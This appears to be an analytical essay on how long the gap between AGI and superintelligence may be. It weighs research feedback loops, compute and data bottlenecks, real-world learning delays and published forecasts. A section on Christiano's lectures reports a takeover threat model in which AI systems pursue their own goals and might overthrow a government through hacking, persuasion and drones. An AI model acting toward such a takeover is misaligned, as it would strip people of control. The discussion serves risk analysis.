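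Bradley is surely right that real-world data is a separate input for designing drugs or running companies. It is less clear that data would stay scarce in AI research, because laboratories can use labour and computing power to produce more of it. Transformer reports guesses that companies already use about 20% of their computing power to generate data. Computing power is the more likely bottleneck. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that accounting for this need reduces the effective return to research by a factor of about three, to below 1. It proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and separately testing how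 much of the improvement in software comes from data. Cunningham and colleagues report that two of them tried to estimate σ between labour and computing power, but the results were inconclusive.

For now, human attention is also a bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that its AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to reply. The share of interactive sessions that people spent setting up and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. This bottleneck would disappear if the agents could direct themselves, but until then, adding agents mostly increases the number waiting for instructions.

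### How strong the feedback is so far

The simple model assumes that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues study the period before that. They ask how much each improvement in AI would have to help research for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

In their data, one more ECI point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. They assume that a 15% increase in research effort provides this, because effort and efficiency have both been roughly tripling every year. The feedback can therefore sustain an acceleration only if each point raises research effort by at least 15%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and its staff came to estimate that Claude made them four times as productive.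 Even if AI had given them no help at the start, that works out at

4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point, which is well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the benefit per point is rising.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates they list disagree. If research effort triples each year, the thresholds are roughly as follows:

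| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 7% |

On the highest estimate, the 9% would already be enough. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill seem appropriately cautious in a METR (2026) research note, where they call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

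The AI companies' own figures are all rising, but few of them measure research output. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a share that Anthropic calculated itself. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds the models useful, but it measures effort. If effort grows much faster than progress, the return to research is lower than people thought.

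The 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is better evidence because it measures progress. Rodriguez says METR concluded that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* also reports METR's caution that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

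Doubling the pace of overall progress takes much more than doubling research labour. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that the Manhattan Project would not have finished in half the time if its physicists had thought twice as fast. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. On Davidson's assumption that labour accounts for half of software progress, software would then improve about 3.5 times as fast. If software and computing power had contributed equally to progress before, overall progress would be about 2.2 times as fast. If labour accounts for only a third of software progress, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, overall progress would be about 1.6 times as fast. Both overall figures are within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so this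 comparison does not show how severe the compute bottleneck is.

Davidson expects the same twofold speed-up at AI-human parity, but Anthropic does not seem to have reached parity yet. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR found AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People and AIs working together can apparently double the pace before AIs alone can match the people.

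Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", defined as twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research. The company has said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company already has, and says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

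Whether a speed-up compounds depends on *r*, which can't be inferred from one speed-up alone. Companies get a boost whenever they hand more of the work to AI, but progress can slow down again afterwards if the feedback is too weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* notes that research can be fast without amplifying itself, and that it can start to amplify itself before anyone notices an acceleration. A series of measurements would be more informative. Once AI has taken over nearly all the research, *r* is close to 1 if AI keeps improving at a steady rate, and higher if each doubling takes less time than the last.

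METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. This mildly supports Davidson's side, but AI that still learns from human experts and works mostly with human inventions has not yet faced the full effect of the human-quality ceiling or the paradigm tax.

Uneven progress within AI research could also produce a spurt that fades. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI becomes able to improve only one. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

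Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms and the broad ones that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones are needed to keep the feedback loop going. A laboratory's software could double ten times in two years while its systems became only slightly better at running a company, if that skill depended on data the laboratory did not have. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, but add that it might produce a sample-efficient algorithm that turns narrow progress into broad progress.

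## Timing the collection of real-world feedback

Even if automated researchers find an algorithm that learns a job from as little experience as a person needs, somebody still has to supply that experience. How long that takes depends on how soon results come back, how many attempts can run at once, how much damage a failure does and who can refuse permission. These factors vary enormously between jobs.

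If a system needs *n* attempts, *m* of them can run at once and each takes a time *d* to produce a result, the wait is at least

⌈*n*/*m*⌉ × *d*

where the brackets mean rounding up. A sales system that needs to send 1,000 emails, each with a three-day wait for a reply, would take more than eight years if it sent them one at a time and three days if it sent them all on Monday. But it could not improve on its best email until Thursday, when the replies were in. If it needs *k* rounds, each building on the results of the last, the wait is at least *k* × *d*, however many emails go out in each round.

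Cost and permission matter mainly because they limit *m*. A shop might let an AI system send a thousand badly written emails, but no regulator will allow a thousand unreliable self-driving cars on the roads at once.

The table's pace for driving comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo (2026) reports over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and a later update (Waymo, 2026) reports over 270 million by the end of June. The other entries are rough orders of magnitude and vary a lot within each field.

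| Domain | Delay before a result | Attempts at once | Cost of a failure | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Seconds for a test, days for a review, months for some bugs | Millions, if there are enough chips | Usually low, since programmers can undo a change | Whoever owns the code |
| Sales | Days for an email, up to a year for a large contract | Thousands of emails, or a few dozen large deals | A lost customer | The seller and its customers |
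| Chip manufacture | About three months for a wafer to pass through the factory | Thousands of wafers, but few spare production lines | Ruined wafers, some worth over $10,000 each | A handful of manufacturers |
| Driving | Seconds for a near miss, months for a reliable crash rate | About 50 million driverless miles a quarter at Waymo | Injury or death | Regulators |
| Drug development | Six to ten years of human trials | Thousands of patients per drug | Harm to patients, and often over $100 million | Regulators, ethics boards and patients |
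| Running a large company | Three months for a quarterly report, five years or more for a strategy | One strategy per company | Possibly thousands of jobs | Boards and shareholders |

A long feedback delay holds back only the skills that depend on that feedback. An AI system could learn to write a good sales email within weeks, even if it took years to learn which customers stay loyal.

### Recording people at work

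Davidson's plan for collecting job data quickly relies on a large *m*. In the Forethought essay, he imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing video cameras on their heads for four months. Since

1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333

AI would end up with more than 300 years of experience, or about eight working lives.

American government statistics list about 870 occupations. If we round that up to 1,000, the plan needs a million recorders, or about one American worker in 160. Paying each an extra $10,000 would cost $10 billion. According to Transformer, AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, so the cost is large but not absurd.

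The recordings would be much less useful to today's algorithms. At 160 hours a month, each occupation would yield 640,000 hours. Reed guesses that, without the internet, AI coding would have needed at least ten billion hours of labour, which is about 16,000 times as much.

Even a very efficient learner would miss some of what people learn in eight careers. If an engineer approves a bridge design in the second month of recording, the footage will not show whether the bridge cracks nine years later. If the recording runs from June to September, most accountants will not close a financial year during that time. An event that happens to each worker once a decade should appear about 33 times, but an emergency that only one worker in a hundred faces in a career has about an 8% chance of appearing.

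Companies could fill part of this gap from their archives. A bank knows which of its borrowers from 2018 have repaid, so an AI system could watch how loan officers decide now and look up how similar decisions turned out. But archived data can be misleading. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the health software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the old records partly contained the answer it was meant to predict.

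An expert's reasons for doing something are even harder to record. A camera may show a buyer turning down a supplier, but not that the supplier's vague answer about delivery dates reminded her of a firm that went bankrupt. She could narrate her reasoning, but people often explain their own judgements badly.

Manual work has a similar problem that better equipment can solve. Hands hide what they are holding, and video doesn't show how hard they grip. Clark's *Import AI 480* describes a thin glove from Meta that measures the force at each fingertip and tracks the hand when a camera can't see it.

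Davidson accepts that recording would be slower for skills specific to one role. Perhaps only one person knows how to keep a particular factory's old kiln running. An AI system would have to shadow her as an apprentice does, so hiring more recorders would not help.

### A factory full of cameras

Reed doubts that even a huge number of recordings would be enough. He gave Transformer the example of every employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wearing a camera, narrating their work and helping the AI when it ran into trouble. TSMC has more than 80,000 employees, so four months of recording would yield over 26,000 years of experience. Reed suspects that the AI company would need months of this data just to begin, that its first attempt would fail, and that its researchers would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects problems like these to add several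 years.

Repeated rounds of production and retraining could cause a delay that long even if there were enough recordings. Suppose a wafer takes three months to pass through the factory, and researchers need another three to retrain the system and agree on the next change. Five rounds would then take two and a half years. Engineers can shorten this by measuring half-finished wafers and by trying different changes on different wafers at once. A better learner would need fewer rounds, but nobody knows whether it would need five or two, so Reed's "several years" is plausible but not well supported.

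The supply of experts can limit data collection more than the number of cameras does. Peter McIntyre's company builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. The work requires red teamers, specialists who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and McIntyre told Transformer there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He also thinks recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current training methods to use directly.

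Prompt injection is a young speciality with few experts, though, while the world has tens of millions of nurses. A shortage of experts will matter most when a developer wants a model to surpass the best few people in a small field, because only they can show it what the best work looks like.

### How self-driving cars learned

Google began its self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, in January 2009. Its cars finished their first million miles with nobody at the wheel 14 years later, in January 2023 (Waymo, 2023). The next 270 million miles took about three and a half years. At their spring 2026 pace, the cars drive a million miles in less than two days.

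The service has also grown quickly. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and that Waymo now operates in 15 markets. Hubbard's (2026) *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* reports from the regulator's data that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, a record for the state. The cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles, but those miles still gave them practice.

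Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares the development of self-driving cars to that of AlphaZero. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. AlphaZero went through a similar loop in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades. The essay attributes the difference to safety, which limited how much developers could expand driving in each round. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* also attributes much of the delay to the field trials needed to gather data for each new generation of software.

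The mileage figures fit this explanation. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a company's fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death for the company to be 95% confident that its death rate was lower than that. No responsible company would have driven that far in 2015 to find out. Waymo could expand before reaching that distance because less serious crashes are more common and provide earlier evidence. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers have in the same areas, though this is the company's own analysis.

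Safety was only one reason for the delay. Researchers also spent some of those 14 years inventing methods that a newcomer could now start with. In 2009, neural networks could not reliably recognise a pedestrian in a photograph, and the Transformer was eight years away.

Tesla's experience suggests that even a huge archive of supervised driving does not quickly produce a car that can drive alone. Its customers have driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance software switched on, but by October 2026 its robotaxis had driven only about 3.3 million miles without supervision. The comparison with Waymo is imperfect because Tesla relies mainly on cameras, while Waymo also uses laser sensors and detailed maps.

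Waymo's trouble on freeways is better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view than the two decades, because by 2026 the company had modern methods, plenty of money and a vast amount of data. In May, some of its cars drove into construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in several cities and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. After the company made its corrections, three cars entered an active construction closure near San Francisco on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November.

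The California regulator says the similar incidents in May happened on the 18th, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. It therefore took five and a half months to discover that the correction had not worked. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

Unusual situations caused much of the rest of the trouble. CBS News also describes Waymo cars driving into flooded streets and passing school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Yet Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own finding that the cars' crash rate per million miles is falling. A system can be better than people at ordinary driving and still have rare failures that take a great deal of driving to find.

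Building and deploying the machines also takes time. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Aurora plans to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030. Even if its software were perfect tomorrow, Aurora couldn't learn from most of those trucks until they were built and deployed.

The history therefore supports the claim that safety slows learning when failures can kill, but learning the next dangerous job would probably take less than two decades. A developer starting now would have better algorithms from the start, and the developer Davidson expects would need far fewer miles.

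### What is different in an office

If an AI system drafts a bad payment reminder, a supervisor can catch it before it goes out, and the system can draft another in a second. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that booking travel and answering customers are much less consequential than driving, but they say mistakes are still serious enough to make it hard for AI agents to learn on the job. They add that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so the learning may have to happen separately in each industry and, for complex tasks, in each organisation.

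Supervision reduces the harm from mistakes but also removes some of the feedback. If a manager rewrites every draft, the system learns what the manager likes but not how customers would have responded to the original. To get that feedback, the company has to send some drafts unedited, and it will sensibly start with the least important ones.

When Waymo enters a new city, it similarly starts with closed-course trials and then tests in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). An office could go through its phases much faster, because it can tolerate a mistake in one letter out of a thousand and needs only a few thousand letters to check that the error rate is that low.

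Office software also tends to wait for the user. On Realtime-Bench, a set of 50 games and web tasks, Clark reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 36% when the clock kept running. When the testers paused the clock while the models were thinking, models that reasoned at length passed closer to 70% or 80%. Answering emails is like the paused version and a sales call is more like the running one, so practice on written sales may not prepare a system to sell by phone.

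Davidson's estimate of a few months looks reasonable for work that is easy to undo and produces results within a week or two, since twelve weeks would allow six two-week rounds of feedback. The estimate looks too short for an office job such as negotiating five-year supply contracts, where a clause that seemed harmless at signing may turn out to be expensive in the fourth year.

### Results that take ten years

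A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years will give a more precise answer with 10,000 patients than with 100, but it will take ten years either way.

New drugs usually go through three phases of human trials. Researchers first give the drug to a few dozen people to check that it is safe, then to a few hundred to find the right dose and look for signs that it works, and finally to hundreds or thousands to measure the benefit. Each phase depends on the results of the previous one. The process typically takes six to ten years, and about nine in ten drugs fail along the way.

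AI could certainly shorten the paperwork, the search for patients and the analysis, but not the time the body takes to respond.

The most promising way to shorten that wait is to measure something that changes earlier. In people with HIV, the amount of virus in the blood predicts who will become ill, so researchers can judge a new drug within about a year, and often sooner, without waiting for patients to develop AIDS.

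Other early markers have failed badly. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo. The drugs improved the marker but harmed the patients, an example of Goodhart's law.

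A better model of the disease might have predicted this, and AI could help to find more reliable markers. Checking a new marker doesn't always take another ten years, because hospitals and research institutes have kept blood samples from patients whose later health is already on record. An AI system could search those samples for chemicals that predicted who became ill. But researchers could not tell from the samples whether a new drug that changed the chemical would also prevent the illness.

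A good marker could save decades. Suppose an AI system needs five rounds of drugs, each designed using the results of the last, to become better than any human drug designer. At eight years a round, that would take 40 years, but with a marker that responds within six months, it would take two and a half. Neither figure includes trials that merely confirm a finished drug.

Ageing is the extreme case. Transformer suggests that AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow it. It notes that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects very rapid progress, agrees that experiments that must be done one after another will cause delays. An AI system could first try many ideas on mice, which live for only two or three years, but mice often respond to drugs differently from people.

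A recent proof in quantum computing shows how quickly AI can work when no step needs an experiment. In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Clark quotes the start-up Physical Superintelligence as saying that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, completed a proof on its third day of work. The proof passed verification in Lean, and the system then improved the result twice. Anyone who wanted to build a quantum computer that used the theorem would still have to make the chips, cool them and measure their errors.

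### Getting permission to learn

Many businesses rely on their data to keep competitors away. An insurer that has spent 40 years learning which claims are fraudulent does not want to train an AI system that its rivals can rent next month. In the Forethought essay, Davidson says the most successful sales pitch to businesses today is "we will never train on your data".

Davidson expects AI companies to change this by paying firms for their data. An AI trained on one firm's data could create far more value across the economy than the firm could earn by keeping it private, so an AI company could offer the firm more than all of its expected future profits, perhaps partly in the AI company's shares. He recognises that some chief executives would refuse because they want to run their own businesses, and others would hold out for a better price.

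Davidson has more faith in exclusive contracts. An AI company would train a version of its model on an insurer's data and agree to let only that insurer use it, so the insurer would keep its advantage. He admits that customers might not trust an AI company to keep its word, and that employees might resist training their replacements. But he thinks that once one firm in a competitive industry adopted AI, the others could not put off doing the same for long.

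Exclusive contracts slow learning. Suppose an efficient algorithm needs 1,000 storm claims to match a professional assessor, and an insurer handles 500 a year. Under an exclusive contract with that insurer, the AI needs two years of new claims. If ten such insurers pooled their data, it would need about ten weeks. Old claims could shorten either wait if the insurers had recorded how their assessors made decisions.

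Reed suggests that if too many customers refuse to share their data, an AI company could enter their industries itself, one at a time. An AI company that owned an insurer would see every claim and outcome, but it would need a licence, capital and customers, which take time to acquire.

How much access AI companies get also depends on how widely people use their systems. Narayanan writes in slides hosted by the World Bank that "learning from the internet is over" and that AI now has to learn by doing. He and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Americans work roughly 280 billion hours a year, so even 0.5% comes to 1.4 billion hours, more than twice what Davidson's million recorders would produce. Ordinary use was therefore already producing enough by volume, but much of it was in a few kinds of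 work. AI companies also often have no right to train on it and no way to find out how the work turned out.

The most recent version of Narayanan's argument is AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote he gave to machine learning researchers in Seoul in July. He divides the effect of AI into four stages: models become more capable, companies build products from them, people start to use the products, and organisations rearrange themselves to get the full benefit. Narayanan says the last stage takes decades and has not really begun, even in software engineering.

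His main example is the electric factory. Owners first replaced steam engines with electric power and changed nothing else, which did not work well. It took about 40 years to work out that electricity could go wherever they needed it, which let them arrange the whole factory around the assembly line.

This is good evidence that the economy will change slowly, but weaker evidence about how slowly AI will learn. A developer could learn from the first twenty factories to reorganise and apply the lessons to the rest, although those twenty would still have to reorganise in real time. Narayanan also says that his framework applies unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, so we can't use it to settle whether that will happen.

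Regulators and businesses that permit an AI system to collect real-world feedback can later withdraw that permission. California's ban covers testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo can collect new freeway data there only with specialists behind the wheel. The number of specialists therefore limits how many cars can collect data at once. After a security breach, a business could similarly restrict its AI agents by cutting off their internet access or having a person approve every command. If each approval takes one minute, an agent that could try 10,000 actions a day would be limited to 480 in an eight-hour shift, and it would get no feedback on what the rejected actions would have done.

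## Assembling and checking the forecast

The time from AGI to superintelligence is usually less than the research time plus the time spent on data, because an AI company can work on both at once. While its automated researchers look for a better learning algorithm, the company can sign contracts, buy old records and film people at work. Practice has to come later, because a system cannot get feedback on its own attempts before it exists.

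Counting from AI-human parity, the total is roughly

*T* = max(*aS*, *C*) + *L* + *E*

where

- *S* is how long the software research would take if data were no problem, and *a* is how much data problems stretch it;
- *C* is how long it takes to collect data that doesn't depend on the new system;
- *L* is how long the new system then spends learning real jobs;
- *E* is the length of any experiment that the definition of superintelligence requires the finished system to complete.

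Only the longer of *aS* and *C* counts toward the total. If the research takes 24 months and the filming takes four, faster filming saves no time. Better researchers would save no time if the filming took 30 months instead. The formula slightly overstates the total, because a company would probably try early versions of its algorithm on real jobs before finishing the research.

### Three cases

Tom Davidson's views supply the fast case. He writes in the Forethought essay that a software intelligence explosion would compress many years of progress into one, so *S* is 12 months. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled that, so *a* is at most 2. Four months of filming fits easily inside the research period, and he guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year afterwards. With no required experiment, the total is

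max(24, 4) + 12 + 0 = 36 months

Three years is the upper end of the fast case, but that figure is only as reliable as Davidson's judgements. The period also ends when AI can do most work, so a forecaster who calls the result superintelligence has to assume that AI overtakes the best people during that same year.

In the slow case, the research takes the same two years but produces an algorithm that still generalises poorly, so each sector of the economy needs its own data and its own rounds of practice. If 18 sectors needed three years each and AI companies could work on all of them at once, *L* would be three years and the total five. If the companies could manage only three at a time, *L* would be 18 years and the total 20. These inputs were chosen to match the sceptics' range in Transformer, which is five years, 20 or longer, so the arithmetic only shows what would have to be true for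 the sceptics to be right. The 20-year total also depends on the rather pessimistic assumption that nothing learned in the first few sectors speeds up the later ones.

The third case uses a stricter definition, under which AI is not superintelligent until a drug it designed has passed its trials. If the trials take eight years, the fast total rises from three years to 11, and the slow range becomes 13 to 28. If the drug is meant to slow ageing and the trial takes 60 years, the fast total is 63. The trial's full length is added because it can't start until the superintelligence has designed the drug. If the definition accepted a drug designed on the first day, the trial could run alongside everything else, and the fast total would be 60 years.

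### Which input matters most

Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the others at their values in the fast case, where the total is three years.

| Input | Range | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Software research without data problems (*S*) | 6 months to 3 years | 2 to 7 years |
| Stretch from data problems (*a*) | 1 to 3 times | 2 to 4 years |
| Collecting data in advance (*C*) | 4 months to 3 years | 3 to 4 years |
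| Learning real jobs (*L*) | 3 months to 18 years | 2¼ to 20 years |
| Required experiment (*E*) | None to 60 years | 3 to 63 years |

The required experiment has the largest effect, but it depends on a definition that the forecaster can choose before estimating anything. The time to learn real jobs matters most among the inputs that must be estimated. The range for *S* is misleadingly narrow because it covers only futures in which automated research accelerates. If returns to research effort are low, the same progress could take decades.

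The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether research accelerates and whether the resulting algorithm can learn unfamiliar jobs from little data. If both happen, the gap is at most about three years, and if either fails it is probably five or more. This makes the median very unstable. Lowering the probability that both happen from 55% to 45% moves the median from below three years to above five. Forecasters would do better to publish the probability of each case.

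### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, speaking for himself. Christiano and Wiblin reproduce the first lecture, in which he says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He has no quantitative model and says any number is a subjective opinion.

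Christiano's second lecture was about speed. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he now puts the probability of a sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, and calls his data low-confidence. He cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now complete about 40%. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also argued from mathematics, where he thinks AI made more progress in October than the field had made in the previous decade. Machine learning research is similar but messier and needs more computing power, though AI companies are putting much more money and attention into automating it.

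In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published the following week, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. That year starts in November 2026, not when AGI arrives. But if AGI had not arrived by then, superintelligence by November 2027 would mean a gap of less than a year between the two, so his forecast implies at least about a one-in-three chance of a gap that short.

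Christiano's end point may be easier to reach than superintelligence in nearly every domain. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to compete with or control. A system might overthrow a government through hacking, persuasion and control of drones even if it couldn't design a drug that works. If so, the long wait for medical feedback would do little to reassure someone worried about a takeover.

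Christiano used to expect a much more gradual transition, and such a large change of mind by a leading gradualist deserves attention. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that he expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, though even then he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In Patel's earlier interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, his timelines were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

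In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers with no AI. Their biggest single reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which also influenced Christiano, so their forecast is not independent confirmation of the other recent changes. If METR was wrong, both forecasts would have to move later.

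### Other published forecasts

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which implies a very short gap between the superhuman researcher and this second milestone. For example, if the superhuman researcher has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and the second milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year, then the second has about a 71% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if the first arrives that year. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline instead of a possibility.

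Dwarkesh Patel, whose doubts about learning on the job recur in this debate, now expects superintelligence by 2030. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes him describing the end point as AIs "at least as good as the best human experts in every field". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still says present models are worse than people at almost everything. But he thinks AI research has good automatic measures of progress, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters a new video game. He imagines AI researchers making all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in one year, which would produce systems about as general as people and on course to overtake them.

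One critic, Cindy Wu, answered that most of the work is turning vague aims into measures that a system can't game. Patel replied that public pretraining datasets have improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can do without experts in other fields. That is a fair answer about pretraining, but it is less convincing about RL environments, where the shortage of outside experts is a large part of the sceptics' case.

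Other researchers doubt the acceleration itself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil says they differ mainly over whether better software alone can sustain a long acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

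Some well-known forecasts cover what happens after superintelligence, or something close to it. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicts that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly forecasts a century of technological progress in less than a decade, with less of a speed-up in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Neither estimate includes the time from AGI to ASI, and adding either one to that time would turn a one-year gap into one of about ten years.

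| Forecast | Starts at | Ends at | Time or probability | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Automated AI research, early 2027 | Superintelligence | Under a year | Research keeps accelerating |
| Davidson | AI-human parity | Most work in competitive industries automated | Up to about 3 years | Algorithm transfers and firms share data |
| Reed | Automated AI research | Broad superintelligence | Several years longer than the fast forecasts | Most skills need new data |
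| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | All white-collar work automatable | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | About 1 in 3 within a year | Developers do not slow down |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | An intelligence explosion |
| Amodei | AI smarter than a Nobel laureate | 50 to 100 years of biology | 5 to 10 years | Some experiments still take their usual time |

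Only the first three rows are estimates of anything like the gap itself. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark forecasts a possible start point. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that he gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its successor without human help.

### Why median dates do not subtract

It is tempting to take a median date for superintelligence, subtract a median date for AGI and call the result the median gap. This can be badly wrong, even when both dates come from the same person. Take a forecaster who considers three futures equally likely:

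| Future | AGI | ASI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| B | 2032 | 2042 | 10 years |
| C | 2045 | 2046 | 1 year |

Her median dates are 2032 for AGI and 2042 for ASI, ten years apart, but her median gap is one year. This mismatch arises because both median dates come from future B, which has the long gap. With averages, the difference between the dates does equal the gap, since the average dates are 2035 and 2039 and the average gap is four years. But an average date can be calculated only if every future has a date, and many forecasters think superintelligence might never arrive.

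In surveys, the median respondent on AGI is also often a different person from the median respondent on ASI, so it is better to ask about the gap directly. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did this in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level machine intelligence within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within 30. Those answers are much too old to use as a forecast now.

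### How recent forecasts have scored

In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026) made ten predictions about what AI would do that year. It gave five easier tasks an 80% chance each and five harder ones a 20% chance each, so about five should have come true by the end of December. By 13 August, AI had clearly achieved two by finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem in the International Mathematical Olympiad. A third prediction, a simple visual novel, had probably come true, and the author judged that AI had surpassed a fourth, a publishable mathematics paper, in spirit. Counting all four, AI had achieved four of the expected five with more than four months left. The author estimates that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted.

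AI was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics but only roughly on track in logistics. It was unclear whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party, and a wedding for 100 guests was far out of reach. Ten tasks are too few to prove much, but progress was fastest where a computer can check the answer, as Reed would expect. The author also warns that easily specified tasks tend to be easier for AI.

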